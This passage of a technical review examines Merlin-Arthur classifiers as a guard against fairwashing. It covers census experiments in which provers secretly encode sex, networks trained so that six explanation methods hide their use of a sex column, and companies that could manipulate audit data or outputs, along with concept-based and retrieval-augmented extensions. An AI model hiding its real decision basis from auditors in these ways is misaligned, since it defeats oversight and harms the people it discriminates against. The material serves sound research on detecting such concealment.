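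One repair, proposed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), is to count only those changes to an input that stay within the range of realistic data. This requires knowing which changes are realistic, and estimating that for large image collections takes a lot of computation. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS attack and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detect bias substantially better than either tool alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the same attack, and a quality score called AXE always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. These results against a known attack are encouraging, but a company could design its next attack to evade the repaired tools.

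### An employer who hires only men

Wäldchen and colleagues used census data with 14 columns and made sex the class to be predicted, as if an employer wanted to accept all men and reject all women. But they left the sex column in the records so that Merlin could show it. They kept 11 columns after removing marital status and relationship, which strongly indicate sex, and a statistical weight that doesn't describe the person. After balancing the two classes, they had 19,564 training records and 9,826 test records.

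Merlin could show Arthur one column per person. To make Merlin hide the true reason, Wäldchen and colleagues added a penalty β to his training loss whenever he showed the sex column. They ran the experiment with and without the requirement that Arthur resist Morgana on at least 90% of records. In another run, they restored the two columns they had removed.

| Columns | Soundness required | β | What Merlin shows | Outcome |
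|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | no | 0 | sex | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| 11 | no | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates successfully, but Morgana can fool him |
| 11 | yes | 3.5 | sex | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| 11 | yes | 10 | other columns | accuracy of 0.45 |
| 13 | yes | 10 | mostly relationship | accuracy of 0.71 |

The second row uses the same kind of code as the sea-and-sky example. Everyone's data includes both education and working hours, so Merlin can tell Arthur a person's sex by which of the two he shows. An auditor who read only the explanations would conclude that the employer cares about qualifications and hours. Morgana defeats the code by showing a woman's education, which makes Arthur answer "male".

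Once Arthur has to withstand Morgana, Merlin can't both avoid the penalty and keep Arthur accurate. At β = 3.5, Merlin shows the sex column again despite the penalty. At β = 10, he hides it, and Arthur names the right sex for only 45% of people. Wäldchen and colleagues reported the training round with the highest completeness among those with sufficient soundness, so 45% is the best result from those rounds.

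They describe 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. That goes too far, because many of Arthur's failures may be abstentions. Suppose he recognises 45% of the men and 45% of the women. If Morgana overlooks nothing, he names the wrong sex for at most 10% of either group, so he must abstain on most of the rest. An employer who hired everyone Arthur labelled "male" would take 45% of the men and at most 10% of the women. If the employer also hired the "don't know" cases, the figures would be at least 90% of the men and about 55% of the women.

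The experiment still supports the theory, which does not guarantee that discrimination will stop. If many men but few women have a column value that makes Arthur answer "male", then such values are evidence of sex, at least as a group. Merlin can no longer use columns unrelated to sex as a secret signal.

### Six explanation methods on the same task

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks with Arthur's architecture to predict sex from the whole record. They explained the predictions with six methods from a public software library: Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation, and Input X Gradient.

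When the network had the sex column and wasn't trained to hide its use, it was 100% accurate and all six explanation methods ranked sex first. Without the column, accuracy reached at most 75%, and the methods mostly highlighted education and working hours. Wäldchen and colleagues then restored the column and trained a separate network against each method, with a penalty when the explanation attributed importance to sex and a reward when it attributed importance to anything else. These networks were about 98% accurate, yet the explanations barely highlighted sex.

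The accuracies resolve the objection that Heo, Joo and Moon raised. If no network can exceed 75% accuracy without the sex column, a network that reaches 98% must be using that column, even if the explanation suggests otherwise.

The comparison has limits. Each network had to fool only one method, so an auditor who tried all six might have noticed that they disagreed. However, Dimanov and colleagues fooled six methods at once. The ordinary networks could also use all 11 columns for each prediction, while Arthur saw only one.

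A simpler test, setting the sex column to "male" in every record, would have exposed the concealment. The network's answers would then depend only on the other columns, so they could be right for at most 75% of people. Since the network was right for 98% before, at least 23% of its answers would have to change. Dimanov and colleagues likewise found that their modified networks could respond strongly to the sensitive column when they plotted the average prediction for each of its values. An auditor who can query the network can therefore detect direct use of a column in other ways, unless the network recognises the altered records, as Slack and colleagues' classifier does. Changing the column does not expose a network that infers sex from other columns.

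### What Morgana would do in an audit

Slack and colleagues' trick has no obvious way to work in a Merlin-Arthur classifier. Arthur decides from the feature itself, so nobody needs to alter records to find out what he responds to. Special behaviour on unrealistic inputs affects neither real applicants nor the explanation. If Arthur behaves oddly on features that do occur in real records, Morgana can look for those features and use them.

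Wäldchen and colleagues propose making this into an audit. A regulator would require commercial classifiers, for instance in hiring, to be Merlin-Arthur classifiers with high completeness and soundness, and would take the classifier's own past decisions as the correct classes. The audit would then have three parts:

1. The auditor checks how often Arthur reproduces the recorded decision from Merlin's feature.
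2. She brings her own Morgana, who searches the records of rejected applicants for features that make Arthur accept them, and the records of accepted applicants for features that make him reject them.
3. If she rarely succeeds, the auditor inspects Merlin's features for protected attributes such as race and sex, and for close substitutes.

The first part is easy to pass because Arthur produced the recorded decisions from Merlin's features, so the audit depends mostly on the second. Suppose the company says it hired someone for an engineering degree. If Morgana finds many rejected applicants whose engineering degree, shown alone, also makes Arthur answer "hire", the degree cannot explain who gets hired.

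The bound weakens as Morgana's search success rate falls relative to Merlin's. With equally common decisions, κ = 1 and no completeness error, a soundness error of 1% guarantees an average precision of 0.99 if she is as successful as Merlin, but only 0.5, no better than chance, if her success rate is a hundredth of his. The auditor would therefore need at least as much computing power and as good a search method as the company, and the company has no reason to disclose how good its own Merlin is.

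For small tables, an exhaustive search avoids the problem.

The auditor must also check that the decisions she audits are the ones people received. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes attacks that alter a model's outputs after it produces them, shifting both standard fairness scores and SHAP's explanations. In a Merlin-Arthur audit, she could run Arthur again on the recorded features and compare his answers with the letters sent to applicants. If the company gives her only its own list of decisions, she can't check whether that list matches what applicants were told.

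### When the company uses another model

The guarantee covers only the decisions that Arthur makes from Merlin's features, not those of a different model that the company already uses. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that standard classifiers may be more accurate and easier to train, so a company might prefer to keep its old model and train Merlin and Arthur only to explain it.

Hiding a classifier's real reasons from an auditor would resemble fairwashing, the practice of justifying an unfair model with a fairer-looking substitute that usually gives the same answers. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for such substitutes among simple lists of rules. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measures a substitute's faithfulness by the share of cases on which it agrees with the original. A substitute that agrees on 95% of 10,000 applications still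 disagrees on 500, and those could be the ones where the original discriminated.

One could use the old model's decisions as the classes that Arthur has to predict. High average precision would then mean that Merlin's features indicate what the old model decides. But the old model may not have used those features, since it could have relied on something else that usually occurs with them.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and does not inspect the model itself. The survey describes this as a limit on what such explanations can guarantee, but still describes them as useful in practice. A Merlin-Arthur classifier avoids the problem only if the company lets Arthur make the decisions.

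### Proxies and causes

An informative substitute for a protected attribute passes Morgana's test. In the last run of the census experiment, after marital status and relationship were put back in the records, Merlin avoided the sex column despite the soundness requirement and still got Arthur to name the right sex for 71% of people. He mostly showed the relationship column, with entries such as "husband" and "wife". Morgana can rarely use these entries to mislead Arthur, because hardly any woman's record says "husband".

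Wäldchen and colleagues regard this as the correct outcome because the feature does indicate sex. The audit shows the inspector that the decisions follow the relationship column, and society has to decide whether that is discrimination. An inspector can easily see that "husband" indicates sex, but may not know that a certain occupation or pattern of working hours is common among men and rare among women. The company can also train Merlin to prefer the most innocent-looking of several informative columns.

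Removing the protected column does not guarantee fairness either. Dimanov and colleagues give an example of a model whose output does not depend on sex, but it is right about every man and wrong about the only woman, who deserved a favourable decision and did not get it. Other columns can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

High precision also doesn't establish causation. If almost everyone with a certain certificate is a good employee, earning it may have taught them something, or capable people may be more likely to obtain it. Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from inventing a correlation through their choice of features, but correlations already in the data remain. Wäldchen and colleagues note that other researchers have begun to adapt this kind of classifier to look for causal features.

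The audit also does not reveal how Merlin chose the features. He sees the whole record, including the sex column, before he selects anything. Wäldchen and colleagues call the selected features "verifiably the basis" of the decisions, which is true of Arthur, who sees nothing else. For the system as a whole, the guarantee is that most people with the same feature get the same decision. This usefully constrains an employer, but Merlin could still have looked at an applicant's sex first and then found a suitable feature to show.

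### When the data misrepresent the world

A correlation may also exist only in the dataset. In PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, water is a strong sign that a picture is in the class "boat", although much of the world's water has no boats on it. If the test pictures include enough water without boats, Morgana can show Arthur that water, so he has to see part of a boat before he answers "boat". If the test pictures don't include enough, water passes as an informative feature.

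Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lemma for this case. Let D be the distribution behind the test data and T the true one. For a feature z, define the distance

d_z = |P_D[c(x) = l | z ⊆ x] − P_T[c(x) = l | z ⊆ x]|,

which is the same for both classes l. It measures how far the data misrepresent what z indicates. Suppose the measured errors guarantee an average precision of at least p on the test distribution. Then, for any δ above 0, at least a share 1 − (1 − p)/δ of test inputs get a feature z with

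true precision of z ≥ 1 − δ − d_z.

The lemma combines the earlier Markov argument with the fact that moving from D to T lowers the precision of z by at most d_z. The printed version has the same error with α as the conference poster, so p should come from the bound for imperfect players.

With p = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs get a feature whose true precision is at least 0.9 − d_z. Suppose water is one of these features, but only half of all real pictures with water show a boat. Water's true precision is then 0.5, so d_z must be at least 0.4. A selected feature is therefore either informative in the world or misrepresented in the data, and a misrepresented feature indicates where the data are biased.

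The auditor cannot tell from the test data alone which of the two it is. She has to know from elsewhere that water without boats is common. But at least Merlin shows her the water, whereas the generator in the earlier ship example hid the fault. A bias would be harder to recognise in hiring data, where she may not know how common a combination of qualifications is outside the company's files.

Biased data can also distort the error rates. According to another lemma, the true completeness and soundness errors can exceed the measured ones by as much as the sampling error plus the total variation distance between the test data and the true distribution within a class. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Suppose Morgana can fool Arthur on 5% of applicants in each group, and the company deletes those records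 before the audit. The distance is only 0.05, but the measured soundness error falls from 0.05 to 0.

In any fairness audit, companies have a motive to manipulate the data they give the auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how far manipulated data can improve a model's disparate impact before an auditor detects the manipulation. Disparate impact compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision. Morgana cannot protect against this manipulation because she can only search the records she receives. The auditor would have to draw the test records from a source the company does not control.

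## Does the method work on large images and many classes?

The digit and census experiments used small inputs and at most five classes. Photographs are much harder, and a version of the game that selects pixels from them performs poorly. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan et al., ICML 2026) therefore replaces pixels with concepts, such as "fedora" or "small metal sphere". A separate program extracts the concepts from an image, and the provers choose which ones Arthur sees.

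### From pixels to concepts

The program, called the concept extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers. For photographs, Turan and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP measures how similar a photograph is to each of the 10,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. A prover may reveal 32 of these similarities.

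The experiment on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, used Neural Concept Binder. This model separates the objects in a picture and describes each one by properties it learned to distinguish without labels. The description of a picture has 64 entries, and a prover may reveal 12 of them.

Training works much as it did with digits. Arthur first learns to classify from the complete list, then the provers join, and the program cuts each soft mask down to its 32 (or 12) largest values before Arthur sees the concepts. The losses are also equivalent, except that Morgana's gets at most half the weight. The extractor does not change during training, so the players cannot adapt it to pass a secret code. Training on short lists is also faster, taking about 20 minutes on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, compared with 1.3 days for the pixel version. These times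 exclude extracting the concepts, which only has to be done once.

### Five datasets

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, with images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. COCOLogic consists of photographs classified by logical rules about their contents. The two CLEVR-Hans datasets have three and seven classes, also defined by rules, such as "contains a small cube and a small metal sphere".

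The table gives completeness and soundness as success rates, so higher is better. Both are averages over all classes, whereas the theory uses the value for the worse of two classes. The concept models have no provers and predict the class directly from the concepts. ResNet is a standard image classifier that takes the whole image as input.

| Dataset | ResNet accuracy | Linear / nonlinear concept model accuracy | Pixel game: completeness / soundness | Concept game: completeness / soundness |
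|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.4% / 79.3% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0% | 68.6% / 69.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 58.8% / 70.1% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9% | 95.4% / 98.1% | 96.6% / 99.99% | 98.9% / 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 89.1% / 97.8% | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% |

The pixel game's high soundness on photographs means little, because an Arthur who always abstains would have 100% soundness. On CIFAR-100, Arthur classifies only 15.3% of images correctly even when Merlin chooses the pixels to help him. He is unlikely to do better with Morgana's pixels, so most of his 96.3% soundness must come from abstaining.

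The pixel game does worst on the smallest pictures and works well on 128-by-128 CLEVR-Hans pictures, so image size does not explain the failure. Mask size may matter more. Merlin could show 1,500 pixels (9%) of a CLEVR-Hans picture, but only 32 (3%) of a CIFAR-100 picture and 1,000 (2%) of an ImageNet picture. Variational Information Pursuit, a method without an adversary that reveals a picture patch by patch, reaches about 60% on CIFAR-100 after seven patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Parts of these small pictures can therefore contain far more evidence than the pixel game extracted, if a method shows more pixels and keeps neighbouring ones together.

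The concept game beats ResNet on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but much of its advantage may come from CLIP. Before the provers joined, Arthur reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet-1k and 81.4% on COCOLogic using the full list of similarities. If these figures come from comparable test images, restricting Arthur to 32 concepts lowered accuracy by 2.6, 10.0 and 6.0 percentage points. On photographs, the concept models in the table received a sparser version of CLIP's output, which may partly explain their lower accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans, where the nonlinear concept model and Arthur start from the same concepts, the game does not reduce accuracy.

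Smaller masks reduce completeness further. With four concepts, Arthur still correctly classifies 69.3% of the CIFAR-100 validation images and 56.0% of the ImageNet ones. Training can also fail. With eight concepts, completeness on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 22 points across runs.

Turan and colleagues also trained Arthur without a penalty for being fooled. Completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet-1k. Even a small weight on Morgana's loss restored soundness almost completely and barely reduced completeness. The adversary is therefore as necessary with concepts as with pixels. However, the soundness figures measure Arthur's resistance to only one trained network. An optimiser that searched each image separately might find misleading selections that this network misses, as it could with digits.

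### What the selected concepts explain

For ImageNet's "cowboy hat" class, Merlin most often selects the concepts "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots", which are easier to read than scattered pixels. For "candle", it most often selects "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover", but a person learns nothing from the last two. Turan and colleagues chose six classes as illustrations and do not claim that the concepts are equally clear for the other 994.

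The word "candle" appears because nobody removed class names from the vocabulary. Arthur receives CLIP's estimate of how well the label fits the picture, though not the label itself. An explanation of this kind doesn't show how CLIP makes the difficult part of the decision.

Concepts also weaken a basic property of the original classifier, that when Arthur sees 50 pixels, nothing else in the picture can affect his answer. The similarity to "fedora" that he sees instead is a single number CLIP calculates from the entire picture. A desert in the background might raise it, and neither Arthur nor Morgana could tell. The game can establish that Arthur relied on this number, but not that the number measures whether a fedora is present. Anyone who uses the explanation has to trust the extractor, despite any biases it learned from its training captions.

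Neural Concept Binder ties its descriptions to individual objects, so readers can at least check which object a selected concept refers to. In CLEVR-Hans3, Merlin selected the small cube and the small metal sphere in the class rule. The pixel masks often covered whole objects or irrelevant background.

### Shortcuts in the training data

CLEVR-Hans can also test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, a property that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of its rule. For example, the cubes in one class may all be grey during training but have any colour in the test pictures. Turan and colleagues trained three models on data with different shares of clean pictures, in which the shortcut is absent, and measured their accuracy on clean test pictures.

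| Clean share of training data | Dataset | Linear concept model | Nonlinear concept model | Concept game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 90.5% | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| 0% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 85.3% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 91.0% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| 1% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 85.4% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| 5% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 93.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| 5% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 86.4% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 20% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 93.5% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
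| 20% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

With some clean data, the concept game has the highest accuracy in every comparison. Without clean data, it is less accurate than the nonlinear model on CLEVR-Hans3, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it has the highest test accuracy in every setting. Its accuracy also falls the most of the three methods in that case, by 5.2 points, from validation pictures with the shortcut to clean test pictures.

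The theory gives a reason to expect this pattern, because a shortcut resembles the water in the boat pictures. Morgana can exploit the water only if the data include enough pictures of water without boats. Including 105 clean pictures (1% of the data) raised the game's accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by 2.9 points but did not improve the nonlinear model's accuracy.

### One class against the rest

The precision bound covers two classes. To apply it to many, Turan and colleagues turn the task into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each class k. The label Y_k is 1 if the image belongs to class k and −1 otherwise. With Pr_k(M) for the average precision of Merlin's features on this question, the information bound becomes

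average information about Y_k ≥ H(Y_k) − H_b(Pr_k(M)).

Turan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't cover Arthur's choice among all the classes at once. They use the theory to motivate their method and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

For many classes, the calculation would be discouraging. "Is this a cowboy hat?" is a question with a nearly certain answer when only one picture in 1,000 shows one. Little uncertainty remains for a feature to remove, and the bound is positive only if precision is extremely high:

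| Equally common classes | Entropy of Y_k (bits) | Precision must exceed | Average precision if Merlin shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The last column follows from the definition of precision. An empty feature occurs in every image, so with 1,000 classes its precision is 0.999 for the images outside class k and 0.001 for those inside it. The average is 0.999² + 0.001², or 0.998, which is high even though an empty feature provides no evidence about the class.

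On ImageNet-1k, Arthur recognises 67% of images. For a class with this completeness, the precision bound cannot exceed 0.67, whatever the soundness. The information bound is then at best 0.01 − 0.91 = −0.90 bits, which guarantees nothing. On CLEVR-Hans3, a completeness of 98.9% and perfect soundness would guarantee at least 0.83 of the possible 0.92 bits, if the three classes are equally common and Arthur does equally well on each. κ and α drop out of the formula when the soundness error is exactly zero, but the failure of a trained Morgana on every test image does not prove that the error is zero.

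High average precision on a one-against-rest question is also weak evidence about precision on the rare class. Suppose a test set has 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. Arthur recognises 34 of the 50 cowboy hats, and Morgana fools him on only 30 of the 50,000 photographs. If all 30 contain something that Arthur accepts as a cowboy hat, the features he accepts for this class have a precision of 34/64, or about 0.53, as a group. The average precision hardly changes, because 99.9% of the photographs contain no cowboy hat.

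### Gaps in the many-class theory

The supplement to *Neural Concept Verifier* describes mutual information as concerning a binary variable, whether an image contains Merlin's feature. This is Shannon's definition, which averages over presence and absence. The bound is false for that definition and holds only for the papers' original measure, which assumes that the feature is present. For example, if a feature occurs in one image in 1,000, the binary variable has an entropy of 0.011 bits. Shannon's mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so it is at most 0.011 bits. With three equally common classes and perfect precision, however, the bound would require at least 0.918 bits.

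A similar mismatch affects κ, which the supplement argues cannot exceed the number of concepts active in an image, for instance 12. The theorem's limit is the number of different features that one input contains, and Arthur's feature is the whole set of revealed concepts. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 entries from 64, and more than 10⁹² ways to choose 32 from 10,000, so the general limit is as unusable here as it is for arbitrary sets of pixels.

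CLIP's similarities cause another problem because they are continuous. Two images share a feature only if they agree exactly on every revealed value. Turan and colleagues note that this almost never happens and conclude that precision can't be estimated from data in this case. Precision probably wouldn't mean much even if the full distribution were known. If no two images agree exactly, every feature occurs in a single image and has a precision of 1, including an exact similarity to "yen" that has nothing to do with the class. One could round the similarities to a few levels so that features recur. Neural Concept Binder's descriptions are already discrete, so it might be possible to compare the bound with measured precision there, as was done on MNIST.

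### Documents instead of images

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applied the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search system. Such a model may ignore the document and answer from memory, or invent an answer when the document has none. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana hide parts of the document, and Arthur should answer the question or reply "Reject".

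The provers use a search program instead of trained networks. The program hides one sentence at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin and Morgana then each hide 60% of the document. Merlin hides the sentences whose absence leaves the correct answer most probable, and Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most probable. This takes one trial per sentence instead of one per combination, but it can miss the effect of hiding several sentences together. If two sentences state the same fact, hiding either one alone may change little.

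Arthur trains on the original document (weight 0.25), Merlin's version (0.5) and Morgana's version (0.25). For Morgana's version, either the correct answer or "Reject" counts as valid. The researchers trained three models with one to four billion parameters for 200 steps and compared them with the same models after ordinary training on the original documents.

The effect was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one place. All its questions have answers, so ordinary training gives a model no reason to abstain. The smallest model's soundness was 35% before training, 26% after ordinary training and 90% after Merlin-Arthur training. Its accuracy on complete documents was 83% after Merlin-Arthur training and 80% after ordinary training. On TriviaQA, soundness did not improve over ordinary training, and for the largest model it fell from 92% to 85%.

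Deiseroth and colleagues also convert the error rates into a score, the explained information fraction. They first restrict the test to questions that Arthur answers correctly from the complete document, and then calculate

score = 1 − H_b(e), where e = ε_c + ε_s/(1 − ε_c + ε_s).

This is the original bound with κ, α and B all set to 1. They argue that these values are reasonable but do not measure κ or α. Several of the published scores also disagree with the formula and the rates printed beside them:

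| Model and dataset | Training | Completeness / soundness | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, HotpotQA | ordinary | 98% / 26% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Llama 1B, HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 90% / 90% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama 1B, SQuAD | none | 98% / 89% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | ordinary | 98% / 92% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 100% / 85% | 0.55 | 0.44 |

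Rounding cannot explain the last three rows. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the formula even reverses the ranking of the two training methods.

A more basic problem is that Deiseroth and colleagues define the two classes by Arthur's answers, with the correct answer as one class and every other answer as the other. In the original theorem, the classes divide the inputs, and a feature is informative if it separates inputs of one class from inputs of the other. Every question in the restricted test has a correct answer, so no document belongs to the class "incorrect", and it is unclear where the assumed one bit of class entropy comes from. The error rates are still useful for measuring whether Arthur notices missing evidence, but the theorem does not convert them into a guaranteed number of bits of information.

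### A stricter test for language models

A model that remembers the right answer can pass the soundness test without reading the document. In a later post for the company Aleph Alpha, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu therefore counts only abstention as success against Morgana. By this definition, wrong answers fell by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training, across five question-answering datasets.

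A weak Morgana makes the score too optimistic, not too pessimistic as Parcalabescu claims. If the completeness error is 0.05 and a perfect Morgana could fool Arthur on 20% of questions, the formula gives a score of 0.23. A weaker Morgana who fools him on only 5% would raise the score to 0.53. Setting α to 1 removes the original bound's correction for a weak Morgana. However, Parcalabescu reports that the sentence-by-sentence method agrees closely with an exhaustive search, which would be a good reason to think α is not far below 1.

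The post also describes a test on German environmental law. The models received files about a hydrogen pipeline and had to decide whether the facts met each of 100 legal conditions, did not meet it, or left it undecided. The files left 22 conditions undecided. An internal model with 30 billion parameters recognised 20 of these after Merlin-Arthur training on other data, and 11 without that training. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and the newer Claude Opus 5 only 6.

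The Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts in total, compared with 15 for Opus 4.8, yet Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy. The Merlin-Arthur model must therefore have abstained more often when the file did contain an answer. The company ran the test itself and asked each model only once. With 22 open cases, the Merlin-Arthur model's lead of four over Opus 4.8 could be chance. Morgana played no part in this test, so it measures whether the model's tendency to abstain carries over to real documents, but it gives no bound on how much the answers depend on those documents.
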